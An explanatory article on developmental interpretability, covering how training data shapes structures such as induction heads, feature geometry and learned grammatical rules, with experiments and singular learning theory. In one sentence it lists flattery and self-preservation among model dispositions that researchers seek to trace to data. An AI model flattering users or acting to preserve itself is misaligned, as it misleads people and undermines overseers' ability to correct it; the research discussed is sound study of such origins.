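# Developmental interpretability: tracing the structures and behaviours of AI models back to their training data

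## What does it mean to trace a model's structure back to its training data?

Developmental interpretability is a field of AI research that studies how the internal structures of a neural network form during training, whereas most interpretability research analyses a finished network to find out how it computes its answers. A growing part of developmental research tries to identify which regularities in the training text gave rise to a particular structure in the network or a particular behaviour of the finished model. Most of the networks studied are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

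### How training makes a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Wavelength" might become "wa", "vel" and "ength". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

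The forecasts depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. These start out random. Each training step takes a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss, and makes that change:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

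Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list more or less everything that goes into training a model: an architecture, a dataset, a task with a measurable loss, and a learning rule with a random starting point. They point out that researchers can inspect all of this and record every weight and gradient during training. But these parts interact in ways too complicated to follow by hand, and nobody designs the structures that form inside the model.

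Researchers keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments of training. Outsiders often don't have access to them. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints.

Training a commercial model takes several phases. In pretraining, by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge, loosely curated body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, selected set, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the later phases also work by changing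 the data distribution that the model effectively sees. For reinforcement learning, this uses "data" loosely, since the model produced much of the text and the scores matter as much as the words. Tracing a behaviour back to this phase therefore requires looking at the prompts and the scoring too.

### Heads, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, at each token's position, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give every earlier one, then copies information from the positions with the most weight.

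A feature is a direction in the activations that represents a concept, such as "this text is in French". On the usual view, single neurons often help represent several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes this as a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. "Structure" means any identifiable part of a trained network that does a describable job, including features and circuits.

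The best-studied example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A model predicting the last word of "the cat slept because the cat" has five tokens as input: "the", "cat", "slept", "because" and "the".

In an early layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies information forward. The activations at position 2 then encode both the current token, "cat", and the token before it, "the". Likewise, the activations at position 3 encode "slept" and the preceding "cat".

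The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is "the", so the head searches the earlier positions for one marked "preceded by the". It attends to position 2, which matches, reads "cat" there, and raises the score of "cat" as the next token.

The induction head depends on information from another head in an earlier layer, which is why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in models with a single layer. An induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so the standard test uses random tokens. Researchers give the model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again, and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. This is the head's prefix-matching score. To qualify as an induction head, a head must also raise the model's output score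 for the token it attends to.

Induction heads may matter for much more than literal repetition. Olsson and colleagues argued that they drive most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. The evidence was strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, but mostly correlational for large models. Later researchers attributed learning from worked examples in a prompt to a different set of heads.

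"Induction" refers both to a pattern in text and to a structure in a network. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines an induction pattern as a sequence in which a pair of tokens recurs within one text, where the second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. A repeated "the cat" qualifies, because thousands of words can follow "the". A fixed phrase such as "United States" probably would not, since a model could complete it from memory without using the earlier occurrence. In the paper's model, which has 3 million parameters (weights), the matching structure consists of two induction heads and two previous-token heads, out of sixteen heads in all. Whether the text pattern produced these heads is an empirical question.

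### What one may want explained

The question of why a model wrote "cat" is about an output, a single prediction in a single context. Much of the answer lies in the prompt, where "cat" came after "the" earlier. The training data explains only why the model has machinery that can use the prompt. The data matters more directly for other outputs. If a model completes "the capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou", some training documents presumably stated that fact.

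Why the model has an induction head at all is a question about a structure. For the field as a whole, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between explaining why a model did X on input Y and explaining why it developed that behaviour in the first place. They consider the first kind of explanation useful, for example to a company that has to vouch for its product, but limited compared with the second.

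Complex behaviours are dispositions that show up across many contexts, such as flattery, refusal or self-preservation. Biderman and colleagues give an example from the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". No single picture proves such a bias, and nobody had identified a circuit responsible for it. OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but did not address the origin of the bias.

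Answers also come in different kinds, and one kind identifies specific training documents. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a chosen component, such as an induction head. To check that the method was not just picking out texts with repeated phrases, the researchers built a comparison set with the same repeated word pairs and triples, matched for subject area and other properties. The examples the method had picked still strengthened the induction heads more. Something in them besides the repeats therefore mattered, but the ranking does not show what it was.

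One can also point to a pattern in the data, such as word pairs that recur within a text, or to a moment in training. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appears abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and that induction heads form in the same window. Dating a structure like this requires frequent checkpoints. For *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), researchers trained their own model of the same design as an existing small model, because the public checkpoints were too sparse around the critical period. They saved a copy every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, and could then see the induction heads start to form just before texts with repeated patterns began to influence one another more strongly. Knowing when a structure formed narrows the search considerably but doesn't identify the cause, because the model was training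 on many kinds of text at the time.

### What "origin" means

To say that a structure originates in some property of the data is to make a counterfactual claim: had the data been different in this particular way, and everything else the same, the structure would not have formed, or would have formed later. Let $T(D)$ be the training step at which the structure's score first passes some threshold when the model trains on data $D$, with $T(D) = \infty$ if it never does. Let $D'$ be the same data with the property removed. The claim is then that

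$$T(D') > T(D)$$

and that this holds reliably over different random starting points, not just in one lucky run.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models on selections of ordinary web text that differed in the share of chunks that contained a repeated word pair. When only 30% of the chunks did, no induction heads emerged. Above that level, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they appeared. The definition therefore needs "weaker" as a third outcome, alongside "never" and "later".

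The phrase "everything else the same" leaves open whether the way text is presented to the model counts as part of the data. Aoyama and colleagues also varied the length of the chunks that the model reads at one time. With chunks of 16 tokens or fewer, the induction heads again failed to form, even though the source text was unchanged. The two occurrences of "the cat" mostly fall in different chunks when the chunks are this short, so the model rarely sees them together. A description of the training data therefore has to include how the text is presented to the model as well as what the corpus contains.

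It also matters whether the claim is about one training run or the average over many. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often mix up two questions. One is what would happen on average if someone shuffled the data and trained again. The other is how each example affected this particular model, given its training history. The answers can differ because data seen late in training tends to influence a model more. A document that happened to come last might affect one model a lot but have almost no effect on average. For a structure that appears in run after run, as induction heads do, the question about averages is usually the natural one to ask.

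The counterfactual test also gives very different results for documents and patterns. Removing any single web page, such as one on which "the cat" occurs twice, has about zero effect on the induction head, because millions of other pages contain the same kind of repetition. But if that repetition is removed from all of the training data, the head doesn't form. A structure can therefore have a clear origin in the data without originating in any one document, which is largely why researchers in this field talk about patterns.

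The direct way to check such a claim is counterfactual retraining, which means changing the data, training the model again, and seeing what changes. This is affordable for a model with 50 million parameters, the size that Aoyama and colleagues mostly used. It is far too expensive for the largest commercial models, so most methods of training data attribution estimate the result without retraining.

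### Where the programme came from, and its two names

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues published a proposal called "Towards Developmental Interpretability". It drew an analogy with biology, where researchers learn about an organism by following its growth from the embryo, and used the work on induction heads as one of its main examples. Hoogland and colleagues bet that structures form in phase transitions, short periods in which the network reorganises itself. They turned to singular learning theory to detect these transitions. This is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Timaeus's First Four Months*, an early update from the research organisation that pursues the agenda, says it was unclear at the outset how common phase transitions were, or whether anyone could detect them.

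Saphra made a parallel case the same year, without the singular learning theory, in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She criticised the habit of explaining a trait of a finished model by the purpose it seems to serve, since some traits are leftovers, like the human tailbone. In a later interview with Quanta Magazine, she gave the example of neurons that respond only to a single class, such as cats, which are often found in image classifiers. Performance improved when researchers stopped such neurons from developing during training, even though one would naturally assume that the network needs them. Saphra advised running analyses on several checkpoints instead of only the last, and warned that observation alone does not prove causation: "Causal claims require interventions!"

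By early 2025, Timaeus had shifted its emphasis from the stages of training to the data behind them. *Timaeus in 2024* restates the aim as understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour. It describes a chain in which patterns in the data shape the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights), the landscape guides training, and training determines which algorithms the model ends up with. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set out the safety argument for this, which starts from the fact that two models can do equally well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. The shift also makes practical sense because developers can choose the data but cannot directly choose the stages. *Patterning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding training data that would produce a structure specified in advance.

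Meanwhile, the name "developmental interpretability" had come to be used more broadly. Kendiukhov uses it for practically any study of how a model's mechanisms form during training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the wider field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it only for the mathematical study of developmental stages and phase transitions with singular learning theory and related tools. They use "Interpretability Across Time" for work that follows Saphra and Biderman, which aims to predict what a model will become and to intervene before something undesirable forms.

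The two overlap more than the survey suggests. Barez and colleagues describe the narrow programme as mainly concerned with explanation rather than intervention, but *Patterning* uses the programme's mathematics to reweight training data and steer what forms in the model. Research under both names also looks for origins in the data. Aoyama and colleagues studied the induction circuit with retraining experiments that did not need singular learning theory, while Wang and colleagues, who work at Timaeus, study the same circuit with tools derived from that theory.

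## Which properties of data produce which structures?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote or edited the training data and then looked at which structures formed. In the simplest case, researchers can predict, with little need for an experiment, the whole course of training mathematically from the data.

### A network simple enough to solve

An ordinary neural network alternates between multiplying by weights and applying a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear function. With two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, it turns an input $x$ into the output $W_2W_1x$. It is no more powerful than a single-layer network, since the two matrices multiply into one, but it learns differently. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the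 equations that describe how it learns.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers used the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and must output its properties, such as "can move", "can fly" or "has petals". Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits the correlations between items and properties into independent regularities, each with a strength $s$. In this example, one regularity separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

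Let $u$ be the strength with which the network has learned a regularity so far. It starts at some small value $a$ and rises towards $s$:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the time scale and grows as the learning rate shrinks. The factor $u$ on the right-hand side is there because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layer. While both are close to zero, neither can change quickly, so learning starts very slowly and then speeds up. Solving for the moment when $u$ reaches half of $s$ gives

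$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a}{a}$$

With $a = 0.001$, a regularity of strength 3 reaches the halfway point at about $1.33\tau$, and one of strength 1 at about $3.45\tau$. When the stronger regularity is halfway there, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. In a network with one layer of weights, both would reach halfway at about $0.69\tau$. The data determines which regularity is stronger, but the network learns the stronger one first only if it has more than one layer of weights.

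Strength can also decide whether the network learns a regularity at all. If the middle layer has too few neurons to hold every regularity, the network keeps the strongest ones. Saxe and colleagues also worked out a threshold for noisy data. Suppose that $K_o$ items form a category by sharing $K_f$ features, in a dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. Each shared feature occurs with probability $p$ inside the category, and features occur with probability $q$ elsewhere. The category's "coherence" is

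$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

and the network learns nothing of the category unless $C$ exceeds 1. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and let the first factor equal 1. A category of 40 items with 40 shared features then has a coherence of about 1.26, and the network picks it up. One of 30 items with 30 features has a coherence of 0.71 and disappears into the noise.

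Tracing a behaviour back to data can be difficult even in this toy world. Partway through training, the network starts to predict that salmon can fly, and later stops, though no training example pairs salmon with flying. The network has learned what animals have in common, and one of its two animals flies, but it has not yet learned the weaker regularity that separates canaries from salmon. Someone looking for the training example behind the mistake would find only the one that pairs canaries with flying.

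The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network on the same task, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which builds on this theory to study nonlinear networks, treats deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning because they can represent only linear relationships. Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a solvable case that builds intuition for harder ones. Language models show some sign of a similar progression. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies of small transformers that learned word pairs first, then longer sequences, then induction and the matching of nested parentheses. But there is no way to calculate $s$ for an induction head from the theory, so the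 idea that stronger regularities are learned first remains an analogy for transformers.

### What makes a model use its context

In 2022 it was unclear why language models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The cause might have been the transformer design or some property of text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested both possibilities with images, which were easier to control than text. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. They gave the model eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then had it label a ninth.

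A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. In some sequences it could also find the answer in the context, because the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. Chan and colleagues called these sequences "bursty". Ordinary text has a similar pattern, in that an unusual surname that occurs once on a page will probably occur there again. To see which method a model had learned, they tested it on characters it had never seen, with labels assigned at random for that one sequence, so memorised labels could not help. A second test used a character from training but left it out of the context, so the model could answer only from memory.

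The larger the share of bursty sequences in the training data, the more the model relied on context and the less it memorised. Learning from context required both burstiness and a large number of different characters. With 90% of the sequences bursty, it improved as Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and again when they reached 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. Giving each character several possible labels, with one label used consistently within a sequence, made the model rely on context even more.

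Most of these models either memorised characters or used context, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both from one model by making some characters much more common than others, so that the frequency of the character with rank $r$ was proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, where the most common character is ten times as frequent as the tenth, the model memorised the common characters and used context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the same curve, which may help explain why language models do both, though Chan and colleagues cautioned that the best value of $\alpha$ could differ in other training set-ups. The right data was necessary but not sufficient, since recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance on the context test despite training on the same kind of data.

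These were still images, and the model always had the option of memorising. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, removed that option. Their sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Every sequence had its own randomly drawn transition probabilities, so the only way to predict well was to count within the sequence. With $k$ possible symbols, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is approximately

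$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ so far, and $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$. If there are three symbols, and B has followed A three times and C has followed it once, then the estimate for B after the next A is 4/7.

Two-layer transformers came close to this ideal. They formed what Edelman and colleagues call statistical induction heads, which attend to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, in effect counting them. At first the models gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted each symbol from how often it had appeared in the sequence, regardless of the symbol before it. They did this for a long time before switching rather suddenly to counting pairs.

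Edelman and colleagues then changed the data so that the overall counts carried no information. The models skipped the long plateau and learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. A regularity can therefore delay a structure as well as produce one. Here, the overall counts gave the model an easier but less accurate way to predict. This does not happen in the solved case of the linear network, where the network learns each regularity independently of the rest. Edelman and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to natural text, a fair caution since most of their chains had two or three symbols.

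Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, did work with natural text. Web pages contain few lists of worked examples, but they are full of phrases that follow the same template, such as "born in Leeds" and, some lines later, "died in York". Chen and colleagues call such a pair a parallel structure. To find them, they took one training step on the earlier phrase and measured how much better the model then predicted the last token of the later one:

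$$\alpha = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(x \mid c)}$$

Here $x$ is the last token of the later phrase, $c$ is the text before it, and the two probabilities are the model's forecasts after and before the training step. A large $\alpha$ suggests that the two phrases involve the same small prediction task. Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one in the highest-scoring pairs. They then continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text, and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

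Damaging parallel structures in the training text reduced accuracy above chance by 51.1% on average, compared with 1.5% for damaging the same number of random tokens. Literal repetition explained only part of this. Damaging the other parallel structures while leaving repeated word pairs intact still reduced accuracy by 37.9%. It also reduced performance on plain copying by 81.8%, even though all the repetition was still there. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the models could still do the tasks about as well as models trained on randomly damaged text, so they had mainly lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

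This is the most direct evidence that the context effect carries over to real text, but it is weaker evidence about how the ability originates than it appears, because the GPT-2 models already had it. Chen and colleagues couldn't afford to train models from scratch, and they chose random tokens to make the models unlearn what they knew. Training on patterns that repeatedly break off into nonsense may teach a model to stop relying on patterns, however it first learned to use them. The effect also varied with model size. The smallest model lost about 70% of its above-chance accuracy, while the two largest lost just under 40%.

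### Predicting induction heads from word pairs

Finding parallel structures requires a trained model, but for induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues reduced the question to two quantities that can be measured by counting. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, as the second "the" does in "the cat slept because the". Reliability, $P_B$, is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before, which in this example would be "cat". To vary the two separately, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set $P_A$ and $P_B$ to chosen values, and trained 60 small models on different combinations.

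Induction heads formed in some combinations and failed in others, and the boundary between them was fairly clean:

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

According to the formula, if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, the earlier continuation must recur about 37% of the time. If only 1% are, it must recur about 89% of the time. More repeats can't make up for very low reliability, since the required rate is still about 16% even when 90% of tokens are repeats.

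The total number of repeated pairs therefore doesn't determine by itself whether induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and the heads form. Swapping the two values leaves that share unchanged, but the heads don't form, presumably because copying is of little use to a model when the copy is usually wrong. The boundary also suggests that text could lose much of its repetition and still produce induction heads, if it started well within the region where the heads form.

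Aoyama and colleagues then replaced the web statistics with artificial ones to test what else mattered. When each token was independent of the one before it, no model passed the usual test for induction heads, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures detected some partial copying. Skewed word frequencies and groups of similar words mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the data had both. Skew therefore mattered less than the Omniglot experiments might suggest, though Chan and colleagues were mostly interested in a different outcome, how skew let memory and context coexist.

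The timing of induction heads depends on other things. In ordinary web text, Aoyama and colleagues could predict the number of training tokens at which the heads appear from the batch size $B$ (the number of text chunks per training step) and the chunk length $C$:

$$N = e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$$

For chunks of 1,024 tokens, this predicts that the heads appear after about 46 million tokens with 16 chunks per step and about 407 million with 512. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The same text can therefore produce the same heads almost nine times later, measured in tokens, only because the developer used larger batches. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a structure's cause from when it appeared.

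The timing formula comes from natural text, and so does the earlier experiment in which heads failed to form when too few chunks contained repeated pairs. The boundary comes from generated text with word-pair statistics but no real sentences, so its exact numbers may not transfer to natural text. Tokenisation also matters because splitting words into pieces creates many extra repeated pairs. For example, "wa" and "vel" recur together whenever "wavelength" does.

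### The shape of representations

Language models also arrange some features in recognisable shapes, such as a circle for the months of the year and a smooth line for historical years. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from counts of which words occur together. For the circle, the key fact is that how often two months co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. March and May, for example, co-occur about as often as August and October.

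The circle follows from some fairly standard mathematics. Put the co-occurrence counts for the twelve months in a table. If each entry depends only on the distance around the year, the table's basic patterns are waves: a constant one, then a pair that goes round once a year, then faster ones. When neighbouring months co-occur the most, the once-a-year pair is typically the strongest after the constant. It gives month $j$ the coordinates

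$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

which are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Word embedding models, which assign each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, tend to retain the strongest patterns in such a table, much as the deep linear network does. Karkada and colleagues proved the link for embedding models and found that the predicted shapes also match those inside large language models.

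They also removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. Their explanation is that a hidden variable, here presumably the time of year, governs the statistics of many other words as well. "Snow" and "harvest", for example, tend to occur with different months, and a model can recover the order of the months from words like these. This makes it harder to trace structures to data, because the sentences that look most responsible for the circle are not needed to produce it. The same regularity is present in far more of the text.

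The shapes match in large language models, but a match is weaker evidence than retraining a model on text without the symmetry. Word counts also can't be the full explanation, because the meaning of a sentence depends on its construction as well as its words. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn which words appear with which construction. They designed an artificial language with two constructions, BAA and ABA, where A and B stand for classes of 20 words each. Words of class M appeared only alongside BAA, and words of class N only alongside ABA. Both constructions contain two As and one B, so a model cannot distinguish M from N by counting which words share a sentence.

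The model learned to separate A from B after 4,000 training steps and M from N after 39,200. When the researchers replaced every BAA with ABA, a second model never separated M from N, even with fifteen times as much training. They conclude that a model first learns a construction and then treats it as a unit with contexts of its own. That may be right, but a model that tracks word order could separate M from N without treating the construction as a unit. An M can stand directly before a B, whereas an N never can, since the B in ABA has an A on either side. Nobody has yet shown the two-step process in natural text.

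### Rules, shortcuts and memorisation

A more familiar puzzle about grammar is how a learner arrives at a rule when the examples it sees also fit a cruder one. To turn an English statement into a question, speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary gives the same question here, but it fails on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the relative clause.

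Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where only the grammatical rule works. The training data also included a second task, repeating statements. The researchers varied these statements and trained 50 models on each version of the data, each from a different random starting point. All the models got perfect scores on questions like those in training.

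How the models handled new sentences depended heavily on which statements they had copied. If the copied statements included no centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one ("my unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), none of the 50 models learned the grammatical rule. If all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most of the models learned it. The training questions were the same in both cases. So the data that determined how a model forms questions contained no questions, and a search for training examples that resemble the behaviour would have missed that data. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result as the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%.

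Variety had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues measured it as the number of distinct sentence structures, or syntax trees, among the copied statements, and kept the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised, applying the grammatical rule to structures they had seen and failing on others. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable, and accuracy on the new sentences rose and fell while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect.

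In these experiments, variety determined whether a model learned a general rule, while the share of centre-embedded sentences determined which rule it learned. When 99% of the copied statements were simple and only 1% centre-embedded, more variety within that 1% made the models commit more firmly to the crude rule. Qin and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. Their language had a vocabulary of 72, and real text mixes simple and complex sentences in every document.

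Even in this small language, results were less predictable when some of the copied statements favoured one rule and some the other. More of the runs became unstable, and those that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the new sentences. The mixture changed the odds of each outcome, but models trained on the same mixture could still learn opposite rules, depending on their random starting point.

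## Why does training settle on one solution when several fit the data?

In experiments by Qin and colleagues, the same data led one model to a grammatical rule and another to a crude one, so the data can't fully explain either result. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training data equally well and differ only on inputs the data do not cover. Which solution a model learns then depends on the network's design and on chance. According to singular learning theory, it also depends on how complex each solution is for that network.

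### Nesting or counting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. A counting rule accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$. A nesting rule also requires $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. The string "(())" passes both rules and "((()" fails both. "())(" passes only the counting rule, because its first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one.

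Each model trained on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 parentheses, seeing each string five times. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half broke both, so either rule was enough to label every string correctly. Li and colleagues kept strings like "())(" out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects them all, and a model that only counts accepts them all.

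They trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay, a standard setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. They trained 15 models for each combination, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Every model labelled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the test strings, 66 models (24%) accepted every string, 28 (10%) rejected at least 90% of them, and only three rejected them all.

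Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical rather than a matter of degree. This fits the one-layer models well, but the three-layer models varied widely, and many followed neither rule consistently. A third group of 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a test string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it would wrongly accept half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training and that weight decay would have removed it.

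The network's design mattered a great deal. No one-layer model learned nesting, while two-layer models mostly leaned towards it. Weight decay pushed two-layer models further towards nesting but pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, so neither rule is the simpler one for every network. Chance mattered too, since changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move a model's test score by more than 90 percentage points. *Patterning* trained another 100 models on the original data, varying only the starting weights and data order. Most counted, some learned nesting, and the average test score was 31%.

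Averages like this can be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results for 80 random starting points on turning statements into questions. When 90% of the data favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the sentences that tell the two rules apart. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average over the six-layer models would describe hardly any of them. A single training run would also reveal little about the odds of each outcome.

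### Accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory treats learning as Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, which gives the probability of each setting $w$ of the weights before any data arrive. After $n$ examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the model with those weights gave to the examples. Because the loss is a negative logarithm of probability, the second factor equals $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss. The total for a region $U$ of weight settings is

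$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

and the region's posterior probability is its share of the total over all weights. A region can have a large share because its best settings fit the data very well, or because it contains a great many settings that fit fairly well.

The number of good settings varies a lot between regions, because many settings of a neural network compute the same function. For example, one can swap two neurons, or in some networks double one weight and halve the next, without changing any output. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measures this kind of slack around a particular solution. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it,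 and the LLC is the exponent $\lambda$:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

If a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and a loss of $a^2 + b^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $a^2$, $b$ can take any value and these settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. In general, an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$, and redundancy lowers $\lambda$. Halving the permitted loss divides the volume of good enough settings by $2^\lambda$, so specifying one takes $\lambda$ more bits.

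The LLC leads to a simple formula for the posterior. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum contribute almost nothing to $Z_n(U)$, because the exponential makes their contribution tiny. The rest occupy a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, so $Z_n(U)$ is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is the loss at the solution. The negative logarithm of $Z_n(U)$ is the region's free energy:

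$$F_n(U) \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Watanabe proved a precise version that includes smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The inaccuracy term grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of that number. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore have lower free energy than a complex, more accurate one while data are scarce, and higher free energy once there are enough. Watanabe calls this internal model selection.

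Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example than a complex one, and an LLC that is lower by 50. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

$$0.01\,n < 50\ln n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{n}{\ln n} < 5{,}000$$

which holds up to about $n = 54{,}500$. At 10,000 examples, the simple solution pays 100 for its inaccuracy and saves about 461 in complexity. At 100,000, it pays 1,000 and saves about 576. The switch between the two is abrupt. Only 1,000 examples after the crossing point, the odds are already about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the accurate solution. This is one reason why researchers who use the theory expected structures to form in sudden transitions.

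No one can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, they take many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, and add a pull that keeps the weights close to $w^*$. They then compare the average loss along the way, $\bar{L}$, with the loss at the start:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\bar{L} - L(w^*)\right)$$

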